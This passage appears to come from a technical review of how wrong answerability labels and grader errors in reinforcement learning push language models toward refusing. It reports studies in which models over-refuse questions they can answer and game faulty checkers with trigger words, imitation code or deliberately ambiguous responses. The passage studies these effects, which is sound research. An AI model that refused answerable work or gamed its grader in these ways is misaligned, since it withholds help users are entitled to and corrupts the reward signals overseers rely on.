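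The derivation would give a different result if the model could recognize edited problems, for instance by their awkward wording. All edited problems are marked "decline", so attempting one never earns a reward. The model would therefore maximize its reward by refusing every problem that looks edited, including easy ones that still have an answer, and attempting all the others. This would harm users who word their questions oddly.

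### What happened in training on SUM

Shi and colleagues trained each of four models with 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% and 50% of the ordinary problems replaced by edited versions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the runs with 0% and 10% gave these results:

| Test set | Measure | Ordinary problems only | 10% edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP, unanswerable word problems | refused | 1% | 81% |
| SelfAware, unanswerable factual questions | refused | 1% | 94% |
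| SUM test problems | refused | 1% | 73% |
| GSM8K | correct | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | correct | 70% | 70% |
| AMC23, competition problems | correct | 55% | 47% |

The large gain in refusals extends to factual questions, although all the edited training problems were mathematical. There are several reasons not to attribute the 8-point drop on AMC23 to label errors, even though it resembles the loss of hard questions that the derivation predicts.

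AMC23 has only 40 problems, so 8 points is about three of them. Shi and colleagues averaged eight runs, which reduces the effect of variation between a model's answers but not the effect of having so few problems. The training run with edited problems also used 10% fewer ordinary problems. The results for answerable questions give only accuracy, without separating refusals from wrong answers, so over-abstention could have risen a lot or not at all.

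The derivation predicts a much smaller loss. With 10% edited problems, the model should abstain only on questions it gets right less than 1.5% of the time, which can't lower its accuracy by more than 1.5 points. For a larger loss, wrong labels would have to be much more common on hard problems. If α were 30% among the hardest problems, the threshold for abstaining on them would rise from 1.5% to 43%. SUM's editing procedure could concentrate wrong labels in this way, but there are no error rates by difficulty to confirm it.

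Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's results are further evidence for other causes. It lost 10 points on AMC23, more than any other model, but refused only 1% of SUM's test problems and 4% of UMWP's, so refusals probably didn't cause the loss.

Larger shares of edited problems lowered accuracy further in some models. With half of the problems edited, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36% to 25%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's stayed between 50% and 53%. These results don't isolate the effect of label errors either, because a larger share of edited problems also means more correct refusals in training and fewer ordinary problems. Separating these causes would take a second run on the same problems with corrected labels.

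### Random errors in the reward

Much more research covers errors in grading answers than errors in answerability labels. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens under GRPO when a grader's mistakes are random. They summarize the grader by one number,

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

where ρ+ is again the share of wrong responses it accepts and ρ− the share of correct responses it rejects. J is therefore the difference between the rates at which correct and wrong responses earn a reward. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often has a J of 0.

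Let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. In the simplest version, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response, p changes over training as

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above 0, wrong responses become rarer and p falls towards 0.
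- If J is 0, rewards carry no information and p has no tendency to move.
- If J is below 0, wrong responses become more common and p rises towards 1.

In this model, noise changes only the speed of learning if J is positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect grader. The last factor also explains why GRPO barely changes the model's accuracy on questions that it almost always or almost never gets right.

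Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps and flipped the pass-or-fail result of each response at random. The figures are averages of five runs on 594 other problems:

| J | ρ+ | ρ− | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
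| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction changes near J = 0, as predicted. Accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones at the same J, and σ(p) offers a partial explanation. The model initially solved about 13% of the problems, so a grader that accepts 70% of wrong programs gives out far more rewards than one that rejects 70% of correct programs, and its σ(p) is larger. At that starting point, the formula predicts about 2.3 times faster learning from the second grader.

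The experiment does not show that noisy training ends at the same accuracy as clean training, because all the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy ones were still behind. The theory also assumes no KL penalty, a common term that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting version. With that penalty, p settles at a value between 0 and 1 that depends on J, so noise also lowers the final accuracy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (Gupta and Joshi, 2025) reports that random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points in training with a KL penalty and a fixed length.

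This theory applies to answerability labels if we compare attempts with refusals instead of correct programs with wrong ones. When the model can't tell which answerable questions are mislabeled, an attempt at one earns a reward with probability (1 − α)c and a refusal with probability α. The first probability minus the second corresponds to J, and it is zero when c = α/(1 − α). If α is 11.6%, this difference is 0.77 for a question the model always gets right and −0.07 for one it gets right 5% of the time. A dataset with a low error rate can therefore still train the model in the wrong direction, toward refusal, on the answerable questions it finds hardest.

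### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Rad and colleagues flip each result independently, so the model can't trigger a favorable mistake. Egashira and colleagues studied mistakes that it can trigger. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and added one fault at a time to the checker. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base for up to 500 steps. At the difficulty they used, both models got about 20% of the sums right before training and about 90% after training with a faultless checker.

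Faults that rejected correct answers mostly delayed learning, even when the faults were extreme. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misclassify its responses. Both models then learned arithmetic. Random flips also mainly delayed learning.

Checkers that accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word "Certainly" was enough to earn the reward, and 0.6% when "python" was enough. In the "Certainly" run, the model stopped improving because nearly every response already earned the full reward. In the "python" run, the model wrote imitation code instead of reasoning.

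To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger:

C = (1/|S|) Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S

S is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage each would have under a correct checker. A positive C means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others. In experiments with three-word phrases as triggers, common triggers led to collapse when C was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative C disappeared before the model could exploit them.

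The checker's error rate before training was a poor predictor of the trained model's quality. In one experiment, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the true sum. Egashira and colleagues then halved that range so that the checker accepted errors in only one direction. The new checker made fewer mistakes before training but produced a worse model, probably because it taught the model to err consistently in that direction.

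### How far "I don't know" resembles a trigger word

On a mislabeled question, "I don't know" has the main features of the "python" trigger. The model can write it at will and earn the reward without working on the problem. It also conflicts with solving the problem, because SUM's reward does not allow a response to both refuse and answer. If the label were correct and a share m of a group's responses were right, a refusal would have an advantage of about −√(m/(1 − m)), which is −1 when half of the responses are right.

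"I don't know" earns a reward only on questions marked "decline", whereas a trigger word earns one on every problem. On a correctly labeled answerable question, a refusal earns 0 and gets a negative advantage whenever another response in the group is right. The share of refusals on answerable questions that wrongly earn a reward stays at α however often the model refuses. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the share of wrong answers that earned a reward could rise to nearly 1 as the model learned the trigger. A model that refused every answerable question in SUM's half-edited mixture would earn 0.116 per question, compared with 0.884 for one that solved them all. Wrong labels of this kind are therefore unlikely to make a capable model refuse everything.

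The penalty for refusing rarely applies on very hard questions. When a model is right 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer. In the other groups, refusing a question labeled "answer" is not penalized. A few wrong "decline" labels can then be the most regular source of reward on very hard questions, and the model learns to refuse more of them.

The penalty is also too weak when the model can recognize a kind of question that mostly has wrong labels. Suppose 60% of answerable problems with a particular wording are marked "decline". Then α/(1 − α) is 1.5, and since c can't exceed 1, the model would earn the most reward by saying "I don't know" to all of them, even those it could always solve. This incentive would apply only to problems with that wording.

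Egashira and colleagues also tried using a correct checker on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays but did not prevent collapse. Preventing collapse took a correct checker on half the steps. Correct answerability labels could have a similar effect, and at an α of 12% they cover 88% of answerable questions. The comparison is loose, though, because in most of those runs the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and a model can't combine a refusal with a correct answer.

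### Errors that stay with one task

A wrong answerability label also differs from a random flip because every response to the question is graded against the same wrong label. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied natural errors that persist in this way. The programming tasks in MBPP have about three tests each, and some wrong programs pass all of them every time.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks using GRPO, for 400 steps and with five random seeds. Zhang computed rewards from the original tests in one version and from a newer set with about 105 tests per task in the other. Everything else was the same, and Zhang registered the main comparison in advance.

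The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected the model's ability. On new tasks, the version trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training, even when Zhang trained for twice as long. On inspection, about 48% of the wrongly accepted programs had genuine bugs, while the rest failed the stronger tests for other reasons.

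These results suggest that fixed errors can be fairly harmless when each one rewards something different. In the largest category of genuine errors, Zhang found 55 distinct wrong programs in 55 cases, so learning one did not help on other tasks. But wrong "decline" labels all reward the same response, so rewarding a refusal on one mislabeled geometry problem can make refusals more likely on every similar problem. The experiment used small models and short training runs, and Zhang makes no claim beyond that scale.

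### Why some studies find tolerance and others damage

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), is often cited for the claim that reinforcement learning tolerates a lot of noise. They flipped the rewards for a chosen share of questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, where J is 0, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4.

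Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion. They re-examined a dataset from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which every answer key was supposedly a wrong answer by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on it had come within 5% of the MATH-500 accuracy reached with correct keys. But in a first sample of 20 keys, Zhu and Kang found that eight were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem, compared the keys with those lists and removed 16.4% of the dataset.

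With the remaining 12,769 problems, the same kind of training led to lower scores than training on correct keys, by 9.0 points on MATH-500 and by 10.0 and 8.5 points on AIME and AMC, two sets of competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. The gap also grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all were.

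The mistaken keys explain why *Spurious Rewards* found so little damage, but not Lv and colleagues' result, because they flipped the rewards directly. At similar error rates, Lv and colleagues' measurements are close to Zhu and Kang's. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, and Zhu and Kang's lost about 3 points on the same test with 50% wrong keys. Part of the disagreement is over whether such a loss is tolerable.

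The studies also differ in which answers they reward. A flipped question rewards every wrong answer, so it favors no particular mistake. Zhu and Kang's keys reward one specific mistake the model was already inclined to make. Their model earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on correct ones, and its responses became less varied sooner. When they used random numbers as keys, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. This drop is surprising because most of those keys should have no effect. It may have happened because only lucky guesses earned a reward.

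The third difference is what the model could already do. Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 4.82% can't all be new mathematical ability, since Zhu and Kang found that rewarding the answer format alone does as well as training on wrong keys. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that models withstand faulty rewards on tasks they already handle well and gain little from them on other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B kept reasonable mathematics scores with such rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B did not improve. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar split when it replaced correct answers with each model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all keys were corrupted, but Llama models earned high rewards in training and did worse on new problems.

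Naturally occurring errors can also hurt training. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

None of this supports tolerating 40% errors in answerability labels. In the experiments with flipped rewards or wrong keys, no single response earned a reward on all the mislabeled questions, whereas declining to answer does when answerable questions are labeled unanswerable. At an α of 40%, the best policy under SUM's reward declines every answerable question that the model gets right less than two-thirds of the time, which would be a severe loss even though most labels are correct.

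### The closest experiments on abstention

No published reinforcement learning experiment appears to flip answerability labels at chosen rates, so the threshold α/(1 − α) remains untested. Two studies have examined related questions.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning on roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, then with GRPO on SUM's training problems. The fine-tuning probably makes refusals common before GRPO starts, so any wrong "decline" labels in SUM would affect rewards from the start.

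*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) compares random labels with informative ones, but only in the supervised stage. One model learned from medical exam questions after the researchers had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Another learned from R-Tuning's labels, with "I don't know" as the target for the questions it had answered wrongly. Both were then trained with GRPO and a ternary reward. Random replacement marks known and unknown questions equally often, so α is 30% and β is 70%. Because the two rates add up to 1, the random labels contain no information about what the model knows. The comparison can test whether reinforcement learning corrects a habit of refusing at random, but not how wrong answerability labels affect the reward, because a ternary reward doesn't use them.

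## How grading errors can lead a model to refuse almost everything

A ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, whatever the question. It uses no answerability labels, so whether the reward is correct depends entirely on the grader.

Suppose that the model's answer to a question is right with probability q. Answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when

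q > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is Chow's threshold, t*, named after a 1970 result on when a classifier should decline to classify. It is 0.5 when λ is 1 and 0.9 when λ is 9, so the model should be more cautious when the penalty is larger.

### How grading errors move the threshold

The reward goes to answers that the grader accepts, which are not always the right ones. As with knowledge labels, an attempt passes with probability q(1 − ρ−) + (1 − q)ρ+, where ρ+ and ρ− are the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates. Answering pays when this exceeds t*, which means

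q > (t* − ρ+) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

At λ = 1, a grader that rejects a fifth of correct answers raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.625, just as it did for knowledge labels with a threshold of 0.5.

| λ | Threshold with a perfect grader | Grader rejects 20% of correct answers | Grader accepts 20% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 | above 1 | 0.875 |

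If the threshold is above 1, the model earns the most reward by refusing every question, including those it always gets right. When the grader accepts no wrong answers, the threshold passes 1 once the grader rejects more than 1/(1 + λ) of the correct ones. At λ = 9, that is 10%, which is within the range studies have measured for rule-based graders in mathematics. A developer who raises the penalty to prevent wrong answers therefore also needs a more accurate grader.

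### The same reward with two graders

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined GRPO with a ternary reward at λ = 1. Training used CRAG, a set of factual questions, with up to 50 web pages supplied for each. The paper compared this reward with a binary one that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. When a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the binary reward gives them all −1, whereas the ternary reward scores the refusals higher.

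These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, as percentages of test questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuned on R-Tuning's labels | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
| Binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Ternary reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| Ternary reward, rule-based grader | 0.0 | 3.6 | 96.4 |

The ternary reward halved the wrong answers compared with the binary reward, but it also lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points. The average drop over four test sets was larger, from 52.2% with the binary reward to 44.4% with the ternary reward.

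For the last row, Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model grader with a simple rule-based program. The trained model then refused nearly everything and got nothing right. They do not report the program's error rates, so we can't check this result against the formula. But the model was already near the threshold, because only 53% of its attempts on the test questions were right before training. If the grader had rejected 6% of those correct answers, the accepted share would have fallen below half.

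Wei and colleagues tried adding knowledge labels to the ternary reward. They sampled 256 answers to each training question in advance and, if none was right, gave a reward of +1 for abstaining. On CRAG, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 37.2 points without the labels to 32.7 with them. They attribute the drop to the fixed labels, which go out of date during training.

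### Refusals that spread until learning stops

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the same ternary reward can cause a collapse even when a language model does the grading. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, refusals increased quickly early in training and correct answers became rarer. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon refused every question. All the responses in each group then earned 0, so there was no gradient and learning stopped.

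Larger batches made the early losses less severe. In the main results, Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.6% of questions after ternary training, and its correct answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9%. Qwen2.5-7B refused 83.0%, and its correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

Gao and colleagues trace the problem to the groups of responses that influence refusals early in training. Most of these groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, so the refusals in them always get a positive advantage. More generally, a refusal gets a positive advantage whenever its group has more wrong answers than right ones, because the group's mean reward is then below zero.

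A single grading error can therefore switch training from discouraging refusal on a question to encouraging it. Suppose a group has four right answers, three wrong ones and one refusal. The refusal's advantage is −0.13. If the grader marks one of the right answers wrong, the refusal's advantage becomes +0.13.

A model's overall accuracy seems to strongly affect whether it comes to refuse almost everything. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two models on medical exam questions and varied the reward for abstaining, with wrong answers always scored −1. If the reward for abstaining is *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when *q*, the probability of being correct, exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. Before training, Granite-3.3-2B got about 45% of the questions right and Qwen3-4B about 65%.

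| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B declined | Qwen3-4B declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's refusals jumped when the threshold passed Granite's average accuracy, and Qwen's rose most when the threshold reached Qwen's average accuracy. The test had only about 100 questions, but these jumps are too large to be due to chance. At the highest reward, Granite refused even the questions it could presumably answer reliably, and the threshold alone does not explain those refusals.

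### Why the KL penalty does not stop the collapse

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the KL penalty, which holds a model near its starting version, can fail as a safeguard exactly when it is needed.

They treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. The model answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), where v is a number that training adjusts. Let v₀ be its starting value and β the strength of the KL penalty. For a single question, the gradient on v is

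σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first part of the bracket, (1 + λ)q − λ, is the average reward for answering. The last term comes from the KL penalty and pulls the model back towards the starting model. The factor in front multiplies both, and it is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. The reward gradient and the KL pull therefore both shrink as the model comes to refuse almost everything.

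The total penalty for refusing everything is also small. For a model that initially answers 88% of questions, the penalty is β · ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 when β is 0.01.

This fading would do little harm if the model had a separate v for every question. With a small β, each v would then settle on the correct side of Chow's threshold. The collapse requires three conditions:

1. Answering every question loses reward on average, because the average chance of being right is below t*.
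2. The questions share a bounded readout. The same few parameters turn an internal signal of limited range into a decision on every question, so a push towards refusing one question also affects the others.
3. Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and a model gets half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 5% of the time. Answering scores an average of 0.8 per question in the first half and −0.9 in the second, or −0.05 overall. The best policy is to answer only the first half, but the net effect on the shared parameters is to push them towards refusal, which makes the model less likely to answer questions in either half.

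The average training reward rises towards zero during the collapse, so the reward curve looks like progress. The gap to zero shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. In theory the model eventually recovers, because it slowly learns to separate the two kinds of question, but recovery can take longer than any realistic training run.

#### What group normalization changes

These results assume plain policy-gradient training. GRPO's division by the standard deviation first speeds up the collapse and then changes the threshold. Once answers are so rare that a group of G responses contains at most one, a right answer gets an advantage of √(G − 1) and a wrong one gets −√(G − 1) regardless of λ, so the effective value of λ is 1.

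With λ at 4.5, for instance, Chow's threshold is 0.82. In this late phase, GRPO trains the model to answer questions it gets right between 50% and 82% of the time, although the reward was designed to discourage that. The common technique of replacing groups that have no gradient with newly sampled ones does not prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues show that it leaves the expected effect of the reward per generated response unchanged.

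#### Experiments and limits

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times on a mixture of questions the model usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. They restricted the first token to two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. They did not divide by the standard deviation in these runs.

On 500 new questions of a kind the model usually got right, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. The model still knew most of the answers, since 94% to 97% of its answers to these questions were right when the researchers forced it to answer. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the difficult questions but kept the KL penalty, and the median stayed at 1.000. The reward signal from the difficult questions had therefore made the model abstain on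 the easy ones. At the end of training, the collapsed model's reward gradient on a test batch was zero and its KL gradient was nearly zero.

A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, although this model was already declining about half of the questions it could answer. The run stayed near zero for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, with a median of 1.0 but a mean of 0.65.

The proof extends to models that write full responses, but only if answers and refusals depend on separate parameters, which is not true of an ordinary language model. The experiments show the collapse in ordinary models only with the forced choice at the first token, and do not cover refusals in free text. All the models come from one family, and the researchers chose the question mixtures to meet the first condition.

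Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided the collapse because its training questions did not meet that condition. The condition may be common with harder questions. On AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when the benchmark was released in 2025. A negative score means that a model's attempts lose points on average, though it does not prove that training would collapse.

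### How a grading error could start the collapse

Grading errors can create the first condition when it does not really hold. This is a derivation, and nobody has tested it in training. Suppose that λ is 1 and a model is right 55% of the time. Answering everything truly earns 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 per question, so the first condition does not hold. If the grader rejects 15% of correct answers, however, the model's measured success rate is

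0.55 × 0.85 = 46.75%

Answering everything now appears to lose 0.065 per question, which meets the first condition. For this model, rejecting just over 9% of correct answers would be enough to meet it.

Che and colleagues make this kind of correction when they check their own grading. They subtract the share of all answers wrongly accepted from the share wrongly rejected, multiply the difference by (1 + λ), and add the result to the measured average reward. In the example, the grader wrongly rejects 8.25% of all answers, so the correction adds 0.165 and brings the average reward back to its true value of 0.10.

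Errors concentrated on some questions can also have this effect. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 60% of the time, but the grader rejects every answer to a fifth of the questions because of formatting. Its measured average accuracy is then 48%. A model that could control refusal separately for each question would learn to refuse only that fifth, but with a shared readout, the same errors could make it refuse the other questions too.

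A grader that accepts wrong answers instead encourages the model to answer. If a model is right 45% of the time and the grader accepts 10% of its wrong answers, the measured rate is 50.5%, and answering everything appears to score better than abstaining. Gao and colleagues observed a version of this error that models can exploit. When they used a language model to sort responses into right, wrong and abstaining, the model being trained learned to write ambiguous responses. The grader counted these as right if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they did not. They therefore detect refusals by matching set phrases, and use the language model only to grade the remaining responses.

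None of these studies flipped answerability labels or set a grader's error rates to chosen values. The closest test is TruthRL's change of grader. The result matches the derivation, but the two graders may have differed in more than their error rates.

### Rewards that change with the model's success

Two of the proposed repairs adjust the reward for refusing according to how many of the model's current answers are right.

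#### KARL

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, sets a new knowledge label for a question each time it comes up in training. If at least one response in the group is correct, a correct answer receives a reward of +1, while a wrong answer or refusal receives −1. If none is correct, a refusal receives +1 and a wrong answer receives −1.

Training has two stages to keep early refusals from dominating. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. For these questions, a group with only wrong answers and refusals has no effect on the model. In the second stage, all questions use the changing reward.

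These are the results on Natural Questions, in percent:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ternary reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ternary reward | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

KARL restored many right answers but also allowed more wrong ones. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, KARL scores higher for Llama (26.0 points to 23.4) but lower for Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). The first stage accounts for much of the gain in right answers, as Llama got only 36.0% right with the changing reward alone.

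KARL's labels can themselves be wrong, because a model may fail several times on a question that it can sometimes answer. If it gets a question right 20% of the time and never refuses, the chance that a group contains no accepted answer depends on the group size:

| Responses per group | No accepted answer, perfect grader | No accepted answer, grader rejects a fifth of correct answers | Llama's right answers after training | Llama's refusals after training |
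|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 50% | 32.2% | 56.8% |
| 8 | 17% | 25% | 42.7% | 40.6% |
| 16 | 3% | 6% | 41.8% | 42.2% |

The last two columns are measurements. Gao and colleagues attribute the poor result with four responses mainly to solvable questions that the method wrongly treats as unknown. This is some of the most direct evidence that false-unanswerable labels cause over-abstention in reinforcement learning, but smaller groups also make the advantages noisier, which may also have contributed to the result.

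The errors could also reinforce themselves. If the model refuses half the time on the same question, the chance that none of its eight responses is right rises from 17% to 43%. More refusals would produce more labels that reward refusing.

#### TIAR

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ternary reward but adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each refusal, where p̂ is the share of attempts in the group that were right. Each refusal's advantage rises by 0.71 if one attempt in seven is right and falls by 1 if all of them are.

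They make this change after GRPO has normalized the rewards. Changing the reward itself also altered the advantages of right and wrong answers, and average accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

The improvement over an ordinary ternary reward was small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B once with each method and report a better F1 score for abstention on 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench and better accuracy on 11 of 24.

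TIAR is not designed to prevent the collapse. Its adjustment always has the same sign as the refusal's advantage, so it makes that advantage larger in magnitude without moving the threshold. Grading errors affect TIAR in the same way that they affect the ternary reward. In the earlier example, a fall in p̂ from 0.55 to 0.4675 changes the adjustment from −0.10 to +0.065. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's mistakes lead directly to noisy advantages.

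### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model has to answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For any chance q of being right, the expected reward is highest when c equals q, so honest confidence pays best. The model abstains only after deployment, when its reported confidence is below t*.

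The weight α must be greater than 1, or the model can score higher by giving worse answers. With α at zero, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 confidence scores 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 scores 1.

Because the model cannot refuse during training, the third condition for collapse never holds. In three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of questions with confidence above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached 98% and accuracy reached 94%. The researchers used a small trained classifier to calculate confidence from the model's hidden state, so they have not shown that the method works when the model states its confidence in words.

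Grading errors still affect the threshold under this method. The reported confidence approaches the chance that the grader accepts an answer. If the grader rejects 15% of correct answers, a question that the model gets right 55% of the time would have a confidence of 0.55 × 0.85 = 0.4675, and the model would decline it at a threshold of 0.5. But a developer who knows the grader's error rate can lower the threshold to 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 and recover the intended behavior without retraining.

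## How wrong labels are found and counted

How far wrong labels move a model's threshold depends on α and β, and developers can estimate both by having people check a sample of the labels. This gives an estimate of how often labels are wrong but doesn't identify the errors outside the sample, so repairing a dataset also requires a way to find individual errors.

### Estimating an error rate from a sample

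A sound audit has four steps:

1. Draw questions at random from those labeled "decline", and separately from those labeled "answer".
2. Have at least two experts judge each question without seeing its label or each other's verdicts.
3. Have the experts discuss their disagreements, or ask a third expert to settle them.
4. Compare the final verdicts with the labels, and calculate the share of wrong labels and a margin of error.

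If a share e of n checked labels is wrong, the 95% interval for the whole dataset is roughly

e ± 1.96 · √(e(1 − e)/n)

Suppose an audit checks 300 questions labeled "decline" and finds that 39 of the labels are wrong, about the same rate as in SUM's quality check. The estimated error rate e is then 13%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points, so the true rate is probably between 9% and 17%. Halving the margin would require checking four times as many questions.

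If the experts find no errors, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. A better upper limit is the error rate above which a sample with no errors would be unlikely. At an error rate of e, 100 random labels are all correct with probability (1 − e)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when e is about 3%. So if the experts find no errors in 100 labels, the true rate is probably at most about 3%.

For "answer" labels, even 3% can be a lot, as SUM's mixtures showed. If a share s of the dataset is labeled "decline", and shares e and f of the "decline" and "answer" labels are wrong, then

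β = (1 − s)f / ((1 − s)f + s(1 − e))

With s at 10%, e at 13% and f at 3%, β is 24%. An auditor who checks 100 "answer" labels and finds no errors therefore can't rule out that nearly a quarter of the unanswerable questions are marked "answer". To rule out a β above 5%, the auditor would need to find about 600 correct labels in a row.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the experts' own mistakes. If the experts worked separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many wrong labels they both missed. Suppose one expert finds 30 wrong labels and the other finds 28, with 21 on both lists. The second expert found 70% of the first one's errors, so 28 is probably about 70% of the total, which makes the total about 40. Together they found 37, so they both missed about three. They would not find those three by discussing their disagreements, because they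 both accepted those labels as correct. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for anyone to spot.

### Audits of abstention test sets

SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that crowd workers wrote to be unanswerable from a given passage. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don’t Know*, inspected 100 random questions labeled unanswerable and found that the passage did answer 7 of them. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 3% to 14%. If the rate is 7% in both the training and development sets and the "answer" labels are correct, then α, the share of answerable questions labeled unanswerable, is 3.4% in the training set, where a third of the questions are labeled unanswerable, and 6.6% in the development set, where half are.

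They also hired other crowd workers to answer every question in the development and test sets. An average of 4.8 people answered each question, and they chose the final response by majority vote, with ties going to an answer over a refusal. These responses scored 89.5 out of 100 on the test set, with partial credit for answers that overlapped the reference. The missing 10.5 points include the effects of wrong labels, differences in wording and the workers' own mistakes, so they aren't an error rate for the labels.

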